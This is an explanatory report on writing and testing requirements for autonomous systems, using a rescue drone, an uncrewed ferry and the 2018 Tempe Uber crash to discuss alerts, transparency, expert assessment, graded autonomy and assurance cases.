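In classical KAOS, achieving every subgoal guarantees the parent goal as long as the stated facts about the world hold, but this guarantee is lost when the subgoals are achieved only most of the time. Suppose the drone photographs 95% of the area, the software recognises 90% of people, the operator confirms 95% of true alerts, and 95% of locations are accurate. If these chances are independent, the team gets a correct location in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, of searches. To reach 90% overall with four equally reliable subgoals, each would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

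The chances may not be independent either. The 5% of the area that the drone misses might be wooded gullies, where lost walkers shelter from the wind. The drone could then photograph 95% of the ground and miss half of the people.

An assumption about people may also be false. Operators may confirm alerts within 30 seconds in a trial but take longer on a real search, when they might also be answering the radio and talking to the family.

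Finally, a leaf may be missing from the diagram because nobody thought of it. A drone that frightens a child into hiding can satisfy all four criteria. Engineers can correct the arithmetic by raising the thresholds and test the operators under more realistic conditions, but they can't find a missing leaf by calculation.

The completeness problem is whether the lowest-level requirements are enough to achieve the goal. Engineers can sometimes prove that they are if the goal is stated precisely. "Support the rescue team well" is not, so there is nothing precise to prove. Even if somebody restated it precisely, people could ask whether the new statement captured what the team needs.

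Even CNA's long list could easily have missed something important. Stumborg and colleagues note that a machine's ability to recognise surrender clearly matters in many situations, yet they found it in only two of their documents, so a slightly smaller search could have missed it. They also describe how American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a young girl scouting their position for Taliban fighters. The soldiers could legally have shot her, but they held their fire because they decided that shooting her would be wrong. People who know the story can write a rule about children who act as scouts, but the soldiers made the right decision without one.

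*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules an exact logical form, which makes automated reasoning about them possible, but its ethical statement says that a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system remains essential.

The rescue service should therefore keep the original goal in the requirements document and judge the drone against it directly, for example by having experienced rescuers assess complete search exercises. If a drone meets every leaf requirement but fails this assessment, the service can keep it off real searches while engineers look for the missing requirement. If the service had deleted the goal after writing the leaf requirements, the same drone would have passed.

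## How do you specify what the system tells people?

The rescue drone's operator was supposed to confirm each alert within 30 seconds, which is only possible if the alert shows enough information to judge it. When a system depends on a person stepping in, what that person sees or hears beforehand is part of how the system works, so the buyer has to specify it just like the sensors and the brakes. In a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, the design relied on a person to step in but gave her almost no notice.

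### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

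| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | By turns an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, all outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car could steer around | None |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an imminent collision | None |
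| 0.2 | The same, one second later | A sound, as the car began a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds, or less than four metres, before impact.

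The design assumed that an attentive operator would see the hazard without help from the system. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also faulted Uber for not guarding against a predictable lapse. Research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse when failures are rare. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing camera.

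For the operator to stop in time, an alert would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before the car reached the woman. At that moment, the software still classified the woman as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. The estimate allows three seconds for the operator to take control, which is how long she took about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging. That was one response to a routine event, so the figure is rough. The other 1.1 seconds is the time the car would take at 44 mph to cover about 21 metres, its stopping distance at the deceleration police measured on that road.

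A better alert alone could not have met that deadline. If Uber's engineers had written the deadline down and tested it with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk, they would have found that the car couldn't give enough notice, and that it needed better prediction or braking that didn't depend on the operator. Uber made both kinds of change after the crash and put a second operator back in each car.

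### The parts of a communication requirement

Another of Uber's changes was a camera that detects when the person in the driver's seat has looked away from the road for several seconds. It immediately alerts that person and sends a report to a supervisor. This description specifies two recipients, a trigger and a rough deadline. A complete communication requirement also covers the message's content, form and stated level of certainty, and what the recipient should do. If the writer leaves out any of these, a programmer will have to choose it.

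Suppose that a city buys an uncrewed ferry to cross its harbour under the supervision of a controller on shore. The draft says that "the system shall be transparent". A builder could claim to have met this by publishing the source code, or by filling the controller's screen with sensor readings. The city could instead break the requirement into seven parts:

| Part | Question to answer | Requirement for the ferry |
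|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who needs to know? | The controller on duty |
| Content | What do they need to know? | Where the other vessel is, what the ferry plans to do, and why |
| Trigger | What sets off the message? | The ferry predicts that another vessel will come within 50 metres |
| Deadline | By when must it arrive? | At least 40 seconds before the closest approach |
| Form | How does it reach them? | A spoken sentence of up to 12 words and a highlighted track on the chart |
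| Stated certainty | How sure is the system, and how accurate must that figure be? | The chance that the other vessel will hold its course, correct to within five percentage points |
| Expected response | What should they do, and what happens if they don't? | Approve the plan or order a stop within 20 seconds; otherwise the ferry stops |

If controllers in a trial take up to 20 seconds to look at the chart and decide, the ferry takes 15 seconds to stop, and the city adds a reserve of five seconds, the deadline is 40 seconds. If the ferry's sensors can't predict an encounter 40 seconds ahead, the city has found the same problem Uber had, but before anyone is on the water. It can then buy better sensors, slow the ferry down, or stop relying on the controller for such encounters.

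Testers can check the stated certainty only over many messages. When the ferry gives an 80% chance that a yacht will hold its course, a single yacht that turns proves nothing. The testers should collect all the messages that gave 80% and count how many of those vessels did hold their course. To measure that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, they need about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

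such encounters, which they could get by replaying recorded harbour traffic. The city should also ask whether the figure would change what a controller does. If controllers act in the same way at 70% and 80%, the word "likely", with an agreed meaning, would be quicker to take in.

The expected response is the easiest part to forget. Middleton's out-of-position warning, for example, has a trigger and a reason, but a reader can't tell from those what anyone should do. Testers could confirm that the warning was sent, but not that it was useful. A buyer who writes down the response also has to decide what the system does when nobody responds, which may be when people most need protection.

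The same event may call for several requirements, because people need different information about it. A kayaker in the ferry's path can't see the controller's screen and needs to hear a horn. An accident investigator doesn't need a warning 40 seconds before the event, but does need a log that lasts for months.

The trigger can also be a question from the user. *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of presenting a system's reasoning. Operators either had to review the information in a fixed order or chose which parts to see. Those who chose performed equally well, with less workload and significantly more trust in the system. On-demand information suits background explanations but not warnings, because operators can't ask about a hazard they haven't noticed.

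### What people need to know

The content is often the hardest part to choose, and researchers have developed frameworks to help. One of them is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, revised from a 2014 version. "Situation awareness" is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each:

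- Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its goals and plans. The ferry might report, "Turning left to pass behind the yacht."
- Level 2 is why, including the constraints it took into account: "The water on the right is too shallow."
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: "Will pass 70 metres behind the yacht, if the yacht holds its course."

Chen and colleagues argue that knowing a system's reasons for a plan lets people correct the plan as well as follow it. If a system has planned around three constraints and the operator knows that one of them no longer matters, the operator can tell the system to ignore it. Without the reasons, the operator might never realise that a better plan was available. Their revised model therefore covers communication in both directions.

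A presentation on the National Academies website quotes the 2014 definition of transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand a system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. By this definition, a display that shows everything isn't transparent if the operator can't follow it. Testers therefore have to examine the operator as well as the screen, for example by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

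Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that used questions of this kind. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. One had only level 1 information, another added level 2, a third added predictions, and the last also showed how uncertain the information was.

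When the display included predictions, people anticipated the robot's future state better, and they also understood its reasons better than with levels 1 and 2 alone. The second result is a little surprising, since level 2 is supposed to explain the reasons. It suggests that a buyer can't assume each level of information produces the matching kind of understanding. The differences were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in people's awareness scores and about 10% of the variation in trust. Workload didn't differ between the displays, and showing uncertainty brought no further benefit.

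Information about uncertainty was more useful in experiments on planning. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked college students to direct a group of uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended two plans for each mission. The students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when the software gave all three levels of information. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with uncertainty as a separate step, and performance was highest when the display included it. Uncertainty may have helped more here than in the robot experiment because the planners had to choose between options and could act on it, while the squad members were mainly keeping watch.

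These results come from a small number of simulations. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found five studies that varied the level of transparency, several of them from the projects that Chen and colleagues describe. The model is a good checklist for what a message should contain, but a buyer still needs to run a trial to find out whether a particular display helps.

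**MITRE's themes.** McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, cover more ground than the SAT model. They wrote the guide for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and sorted the published advice on human-machine teams into ten themes. Six are mostly about what people and systems tell each other:

- **Observability:** what the system is doing and how far it has got.
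- **Predictability:** what it intends to do next.
- **Directing attention:** what the person should look at now.
- **Calibrated trust:** when the person can rely on the system and when to check it.
- **Common ground:** whether both are working from the same goals and assumptions.
- **Information presentation:** how to make all this easy to take in.

The other four are exploring possible solutions together, adapting to surprises, letting people redirect the system, and the design process itself.

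Under these themes, the guide lists sample requirements in "shall" form. They are deliberately general, and McDermott and colleagues warn that some of them contradict each other because no single system should have them all. A project has to supply what is missing:

| Sample requirement, in brief | What a project still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Give accurate, ongoing feedback on reliability | How accurate, in which conditions, and in what form |
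| Direct attention early enough for the operator to intervene | How many seconds operators need, which takes a trial |
| Interrupt the operator only when appropriate | Which messages may always interrupt |
| Behave predictably in all circumstances | Which circumstances, since nobody can test all of them |

To fill these gaps, the guide calls for engineers to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role. The engineers then sort their notes by theme and write short "user stories" that state who wants what, and why. In one story for an Army planning tool, a planner wants projections of fuel use, with their uncertainty, in order to plan resupply. This story identifies who receives the information, what it covers, that it includes uncertainty, and what it is for. Engineers still need to specify what triggers the projections, when they are due, what form they take, and how accurate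 the stated uncertainty must be.

The themes also help find faults in an existing design. In 2017, MITRE used them to evaluate a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. The software sometimes started a task by itself and listed it without giving a reason, so the user had to investigate why it was there.

### Where an exchange can fail

A message can have the right content and still fail because it changes too often or takes too long to understand. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures before anyone builds the system. It uses a common description of decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what was observed), deciding and acting. The person and the machine each get their own loop, and the two may run at very different speeds.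 An exchange can fail wherever the output of one loop becomes something the other observes.

For each exchange, the analysts then ask whether the machine's output changes a lot when its input changes a little, whether it reports how confident it is, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly near the edge of its operational design domain. They also ask about the person, who may use the output as the designers intended, use it wrongly, or ignore it. Finally, the analysts trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

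Larwood and colleagues imagine an airport where software advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the software recommends where to fit it in. They based the example on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. They list three ways the advice could fail: it could keep changing, be incomprehensible, or take too much thought to understand. If the advice often fails, the controller may stop looking at it or start following it without understanding it.

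They suggest remedies but don't write requirements. Each failure could lead to one, with figures that an airport would have to settle by trial:

| Failure | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The advice keeps changing | The software shall keep a recommended order for 60 seconds, unless an aircraft declares an emergency, a runway closes, or a new order saves more than two minutes of delay | Replay 100 hours of recorded traffic and count the changes that break the rule |
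| The controller can't understand it | Each recommendation shall name the aircraft to move, its new place, and one reason in terms that controllers use | Ask 30 controllers to explain recommendations in a simulator, and require 27 to be right |
| The controller understands it too late | The software shall show a recommendation at least 45 seconds before the controller must act on it, or not at all | Compare the time of each message with the last moment for action, and time busy controllers to confirm that 45 seconds is enough |

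The 60-second rule is a form of hysteresis, which means that a system resists switching from its current state. Suppose the software recalculates every five seconds, and two landing orders differ by only a few seconds of delay. Without the rule, each new wind reading could reverse the recommendation, and the controller would lose time rereading the list for almost no benefit. Because the rule can leave the advice up to a minute out of date, it needs the exceptions for emergencies and closed runways.

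The 45 seconds could consist of 15 to understand the advice, 10 to decide, and 20 to instruct the pilot and hear the instruction repeated. Advice that arrives later still takes time to read, so the software must withhold it. A longer explanation leaves less time to think. At four words a second, a 40-word reason takes ten of the 15 seconds to read, which leaves five to think about it.

Larwood and colleagues also trace the failures to unfamiliar data near the edge of the software's operating domain. They suggest notifying the controller when the software gets close to that edge, though they concede that this may be hard to detect. They ran no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that their method finds more failures than an ordinary design review. The method does, however, need only a diagram and people who know the job.

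### When more information does harm

Adding an alert takes little work, so engineers can be tempted to handle every risk that way, but each one takes up the attention of the person who receives it.

False alarms are a large part of that burden, especially when the danger is rare. Suppose the ferry is in danger on one crossing in 1,000, and its alarm sounds on every dangerous crossing and on 2% of safe ones. In 1,000 crossings the controller hears about 21 alarms, of which one is real. About 95% of the alarms are false, so a controller who learns to ignore them will usually be right. Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, even though its remedy left the operator without a warning. As with the pedestrian detector, the buyer has to limit both missed dangers and false alarms.

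Any limit on alerts should apply to the person who receives them, not just to each machine that sends them. If a controller supervises six ferries and each may send five alerts an hour, the controller can get 30 an hour without any ferry exceeding its limit. At 20 seconds each, these take ten minutes to handle. If they arrive at random, about one in seven will come within 20 seconds of the one before, while the controller is still dealing with it.

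An explanation can make people more willing to follow a system's advice when the advice is wrong. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with software that recommended route changes. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third got the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

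When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason helped them choose better routes and made them less inclined to follow the software uncritically. When the age of the information was added, they did about as badly as those who got no reason. This is probably because the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened, and participants couldn't tell which from the message.

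Participants also reported more trust in the software in the two conditions where they performed worse. A buyer who accepted a display because users said they trusted it would have picked one of the worse designs. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency.

The formula for team reliability in the discussion of holistic requirements shows how an average can hide this harm. Suppose that a machine is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, its operators wrongly override 5% of its correct answers and catch 60% of its errors. With explanations they trust it more, so they override only 1% of its correct answers but catch only 30% of its errors:

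- Without explanations: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5% right
- With explanations: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 92.1% right

The team improves slightly overall, but the operator now misses the machine's errors in 7% of cases instead of 4%. If accepting bad advice can cause a collision while rejecting good advice causes only a delay, the explanations have made the system more dangerous. The requirement should therefore set separate limits on the two kinds of mistake, and testers should include deliberately wrong advice in their trials.

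Having people work with the information instead of just showing it to them may keep them more critical. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment that added tasks to make people aware of the situation and of how the software had assessed its options. The tasks took more effort, but people found the work less frustrating. They also felt that they performed better, though this is weak evidence that they made better decisions. Those who worked with the software's scores trusted its abilities somewhat less than those who only looked at them, but this difference could have been due to chance.

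Revealing uncertainty can slow people down. In the planning study by Stowers and colleagues, performance improved as the software revealed more, but response times rose significantly. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people identify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. Mercado and colleagues found no such delay, so the effect probably depends on the display and the task. The delay matters most when time is short. If the ferry's controller takes 26 seconds to decide with the uncertainty on screen instead of 20, the message must arrive 46 seconds before the closest approach. If the ferry can't send it that early, the city may have to choose between informing the controller better and leaving them enough time to act.

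### What the EU's AI Act and IEEE 7001 add

Some buyers have legal duties as well. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, limitations, human oversight arrangements and level of accuracy, but the article doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

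Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article sets no standard for how quickly an overseer must notice a fault or how many of the system's errors they must catch. Its only numerical requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

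These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Articles 13 and 14 also don't apply directly to most cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, which the EU regulates under separate laws. Many autonomous systems therefore fall outside both articles. Buyers of these systems can still use the articles as a list of topics. But the articles don't set thresholds, so everyone who uses them has to supply their own, including those legally bound by them.

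IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, is more specific about form. It treats transparency as something that differs between groups, and has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the levels are roughly:

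| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A buyer can require level 3 for users and a different level for investigators, and an inspector can check whether the function exists. This is much better than "the system shall be transparent". Of the seven parts, the standard specifies the recipient and much of the content, form and trigger. The buyer still has to specify how soon the explanation must arrive, how accurate it must be and what the user should do with it.

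A higher level isn't always safer, either. If the Volvo in Tempe had met level 4, its operator could have asked what the car would do about a pedestrian in the road. But she would have had to think of the question, and she was looking at her phone. She needed the car to warn her loudly, without being asked, about four seconds before the impact. A car could meet any level from 1 to 4 without giving that warning.

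## How do you judge whether a requirement without a number has been met?

Engineers can set deadlines and error limits for a warning. The mountain rescue service also kept its original goal, that the drone should "support the rescue team well", and plans to have experienced rescuers judge whether it does. The contractor could object that a requirement nobody can test is not a requirement. Middleton rejected "adequate" jamming for this reason, and a builder can't price a design when payment depends on who judges it.

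The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They may write requirements so detailed that they conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". They may list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may call the autonomous behaviour "untestable" and delete all but the highest-level requirements for it, which leaves the designer without enough information to build it.

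Testing involves more than measuring, even for ordinary equipment, and the contractor's objection overlooks this. Operational testers have to decide whether a system is effective and suitable, and *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) calls these "inherently qualitative judgments". The buyer needs a verdict that depends much more on the system than on the person who gives it. An instrument can provide that for a speed or a distance, but for "support the rescue team well", the parties have to achieve it through the way they organise the judging.

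### What makes a judgement disciplined

A disciplined judgement meets four conditions, which the rescue service could satisfy as follows:

- **Stated criteria.** Before delivery, the parties write down what the assessors should look for: whether the drone searched the likeliest places first, whether its alerts were worth the interruption, and whether the search leader would have wanted to overrule it.
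- **Qualified assessors.** The contract asks for people who have led at least 50 real searches and have no stake in the result.
- **Chosen scenarios.** The parties agree on the kinds of search, such as an injured walker in a gully or a child who hides. The service then picks the sites and doesn't tell the builder where they are.
- **Recorded reasons.** Each assessor writes down a verdict and the reasons for it before talking to anyone else.

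The requirement could then be: "In at least 16 of 20 search exercises, two qualified search leaders, judging separately against the agreed criteria, shall both find that the drone supported the team well." You can check this by counting the leaders' verdicts, without having to measure support.

Porter and colleagues would go further and keep the exact quantitative measures secret from the builder so that it can't optimise for them, although they want the mission and the overall criteria to be well defined. They also suggest scoring each part of the mission in several ways, using a random subset of the measures at each trial, and barring developers from collecting training data at the test sites.

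Porter and colleagues also want contracts to include evaluations of whole missions, because armed forces can no longer leave these to crew training. They acknowledge that the defence community still has to find a form of requirement that protects the military and that contractors will accept. A builder might reasonably accept hidden test sites but refuse hidden criteria, since it can't design for a purpose that nobody has explained.

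### How far two experts agree

The service can check whether its assessors' verdicts depend on the drone or on the assessor. Suppose that two search leaders separately rate recordings of the same 100 runs:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 10 | 10 |

The two experts agree on 80 runs out of 100, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each expert accepts 80% of the runs, so if they gave their verdicts at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, agreeing on 68%.

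Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the experts could have achieved beyond chance:

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These experts' kappa is little more than a third. They agree on most of the good runs, but when one of them rejects a run, the other rejects it only half the time.

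The rule for combining the experts' verdicts could decide whether the drone passes. Suppose the contract requires 75 acceptable runs out of 100. The drone passes with either expert alone, because each accepts 80. If both must accept a run, it fails, because both accept only 70. If one acceptance is enough, it passes with 90. If the contract doesn't specify how to combine the verdicts, the builder and the buyer can each choose a rule that suits them.

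The parties can use the recorded reasons to improve the criteria. Suppose 12 of the 20 disputes are about whether the drone may leave its search pattern to inspect something unusual. The parties agree to allow this for up to two minutes. Under that rule, both experts accept six of the 12 runs and reject the other six. They now agree on 92 runs, each still accepts 80, and kappa rises to (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. The experts should confirm the improvement on new runs, because they have already discussed these.

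Kappa needs careful reading:

- **It is uncertain.** With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 is roughly 0.13 to 0.62.
- **It depends on the mix of runs.** If both experts accept 40 runs and both reject 40, the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If they both accept 94 and each alone accepts three, they agree 94% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never reject the same run. A project that sets a minimum kappa should therefore test its assessors on a set with plenty of poor runs.
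- **It doesn't show that the experts are right.** Two leaders who trained together may share the same mistaken view of where lost children go. Criteria can also produce high agreement by being trivial, such as "the drone returned to its launch point".

### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

Assessors who look only at how an exercise ended will sometimes reward luck. Porter and colleagues propose judging a system's choice of goals by measuring its progress during the mission and by having experts review how it decides.

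An exercise with one hidden dummy gives a single yes-or-no result after perhaps a hundred decisions by the drone. The more decisions that come between a choice and the final result, the more exercises testers need to detect the effect of that choice. Testers can reduce the number of exercises by measuring intermediate success. For example, search leaders could divide the area into squares and estimate the chance that the missing person is in each. Every ten minutes, testers would record how much of the total probability the drone had covered. A drone that covers 70% in the first half hour has searched well even if the dummy was somewhere in the other 30%. Porter and colleagues prefer continuous measures like this one because they make differences easier to detect than yes-or-no results do.

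The probabilities are still expert opinions, and a builder could optimise for the score. In 2020, Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the US Department of Defense to create such measures. They recommend that the department first develop a standard process for creating them. Otherwise, individual programmes that lack the expertise will probably produce poor measures that nobody else can use. For outcomes such as civilian harm, they would include lawyers and philosophers in creating the measures.

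Reviewing the decision process is closer to how military instructors certify people in tactics. They use some observable criteria, but these aren't reliable enough alone. They also ask students to explain questionable decisions, because the reasons help predict how a student will handle other situations. To do the same with a machine, experts need either a system that can explain its decisions or a model of which information drives them. Porter and colleagues regard the model as a partial substitute for an explanation. The system's explanation also needs checking, since it may not match the real cause. If the drone reports that it avoided a gully because of the wind, testers can repeat the run in still air and see whether it goes in.

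Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and selection, which is the choice of what to do. They argue that testers must be able to tell which of these went wrong. Suppose the drone flies past a dummy without raising an alert. The outcome is the same in each of these cases, but the remedy differs:

| What the drone recorded | Stage at fault | Possible remedy |
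|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of the dummy, labelled as a rock | Perception | Train the software on more images of people lying down |
| A person, whom the drone took for one of the rescuers | Reasoning | Give the drone the rescuers' positions |
| The missing person, but a decision to finish the search pattern before reporting | Selection | Change the drone's priorities |

The Tempe crash shows why such records matter. Sparrow and colleagues wrote their paper roughly three months after the crash, before investigators had finished. They could only speculate that the car had mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Investigators later answered the question using the car's data.

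Porter and colleagues want the formal requirements for almost every autonomous system to include built-in recording. The system should record at least its sensor inputs and its actions, and preferably the steps in between. Human observers can't write down enough detail, and they may describe two situations as identical when the system's inputs were different.

Assessors also need to know whether better performance was possible. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, the engineers built it wrong and can fix it. A more sensitive setting finds more slow vehicles but also raises more false alarms, so somebody has to choose a balance. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like its background, in which case it may be impossible for any design within the limits of size, weight and power to find it. An assessor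 who doesn't know which case applies may reject a sound design or excuse a poor one.

In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues saw no general theory for judging the quality of decisions, even with full records. Researchers could judge it only within specific scenarios. Twenty search exercises therefore support a conclusion only about similar searches, and experts have to argue for any broader conclusion.

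### Letting the machine qualify in stages

Porter and colleagues think that testers should start from the examinations through which people earn trust in their judgement. But these examinations leave out much that examiners can assume about people. A driving examiner can assume that a sixteen-year-old doesn't want to die and has working senses and muscle control, which years of ordinary life have already tested, but can't assume any of this about a driverless car. Porter and colleagues suggest listing the assumptions behind the human test and testing each one explicitly.

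Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate. Porter and colleagues' example is a robot neurosurgeon. Patients' brains differ, the same disease can look different from one person to the next, and an error of millimetres can kill. Hospitals have the same problem with newly qualified doctors, who begin with low-risk work under close supervision. Porter and colleagues call their version for machines "graded autonomy":

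1. The builder develops all of the system's capabilities, but testers certify only the least risky useful one.
2. The system performs that task in service, with a supervisor ready to intervene.
3. In the same real situations, it records what it would have done with its riskier capabilities, without doing it. These are "shadow" decisions.
4. Experts review the shadow decisions as a senior doctor reviews a trainee's proposed treatment. If they are satisfied, the system may perform the next task under supervision.
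5. The supervisor steps back as the system shows that it is competent.

A combat aircraft might first receive approval for reconnaissance only. On those flights, it would record when it would have made an electronic attack on enemy equipment. If the recorded decisions were good enough, it could begin making such attacks, with a person approving each one.

The rescue drone could first send every possible sighting to its operator and record which ones it would have discarded. If it would have kept all 300 sightings that turned out to be real people, the rule of three puts its rate of wrongly discarding people below about 1%, at least for similar searches. The service might then let it discard sightings by itself.

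Shadow decisions work well here because each photograph is the same whatever the drone would have done with it. They are much less useful for judging a choice of route. If the drone would have turned north but the operator sent it south, nobody knows what it would have found, and its later shadow decisions start from a place it would not have chosen. The service would have to test route planning in exercises where the drone chooses its own route.

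The method also depends on the human supervisor, as Uber's did in Tempe. Porter and colleagues accept that a human can be the safety net only where people can meaningfully oversee the task. Testers may also have to repeat earlier tests when a software update affects a certified decision process. Porter and colleagues argue for graded autonomy by analogy with medicine, but the analogy is weakest here, because doctors rarely lose an old skill overnight by learning a new one.

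### Building an assurance case

By this stage, the service might have expert verdicts, progress measures and shadow decisions, and it has to decide whether they are enough to show that the requirement has been met. An assurance case sets out the reasoning. It consists of a claim about the system, an argument for why certain evidence would support the claim, the evidence itself, and challenges that could undermine it.

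Engineers already reason this way about events too rare to test. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces accept systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million or one in ten million.

For the drone, a short case might begin with this claim: "In daylight searches with a trained operator, the drone supports the rescue team well." The argument is that it does so if it helps the team find people sooner, saves more attention than it takes up, and doesn't endanger anyone. The rest of the case supports and challenges each part:

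| Part of the claim | Evidence | Challenge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are found sooner | In 17 of 20 pairs of matched exercises, the team with the drone found the dummy first | Dummies don't walk or hide | Run ten more pairs with volunteers who may do both |
| The drone saves attention | Both search leaders accepted 16 of 20 exercises | On real searches, operators also answer the radio and talk to families | Repeat five exercises with these interruptions |
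| Nobody is endangered | The drone stayed at least 10 metres from people on 400 flights | All 400 flights were in light wind | None yet |

Since nobody can answer the last challenge, the service should narrow the claim to searches in light wind until it has more evidence. Someone should also challenge the argument itself, because its three parts may not cover everything that "well" means. For example, a rescuer might point out that the drone's noise drowns out a casualty's shouts.

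The Department of Defense calls such challenges "defeaters" and recommends that authors document them along with counterarguments. It also recommends building the case while engineers are still developing the system, so that they can change the design if they find a weak point. The drawbacks it lists include the time and resources needed, the complexity of large cases, and the difficulty of working out how much confidence a whole case justifies. For the drone, for example, no formula combines 17 wins, 16 acceptances and 400 flights into one figure.

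Another known weakness is that authors tend to look for support for their own claim. A builder that will be paid if the service accepts the drone has an incentive to stop collecting evidence once the results look good, and to include only the challenges it can answer. An honest engineer who has worked on the design for years can do the same without noticing. Listing defeaters helps only partly if the person making the claim also chooses them.

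### Trying to break the system

Tate and Sparrow propose looking for evidence that a system is not dependable. They take their idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can't prove a general theory true but can try to prove it false. On this approach, a system is dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to show that it isn't, and have failed. Tate and Sparrow contrast this with current practice, in which testers do only enough testing to conclude that a system has met a threshold.

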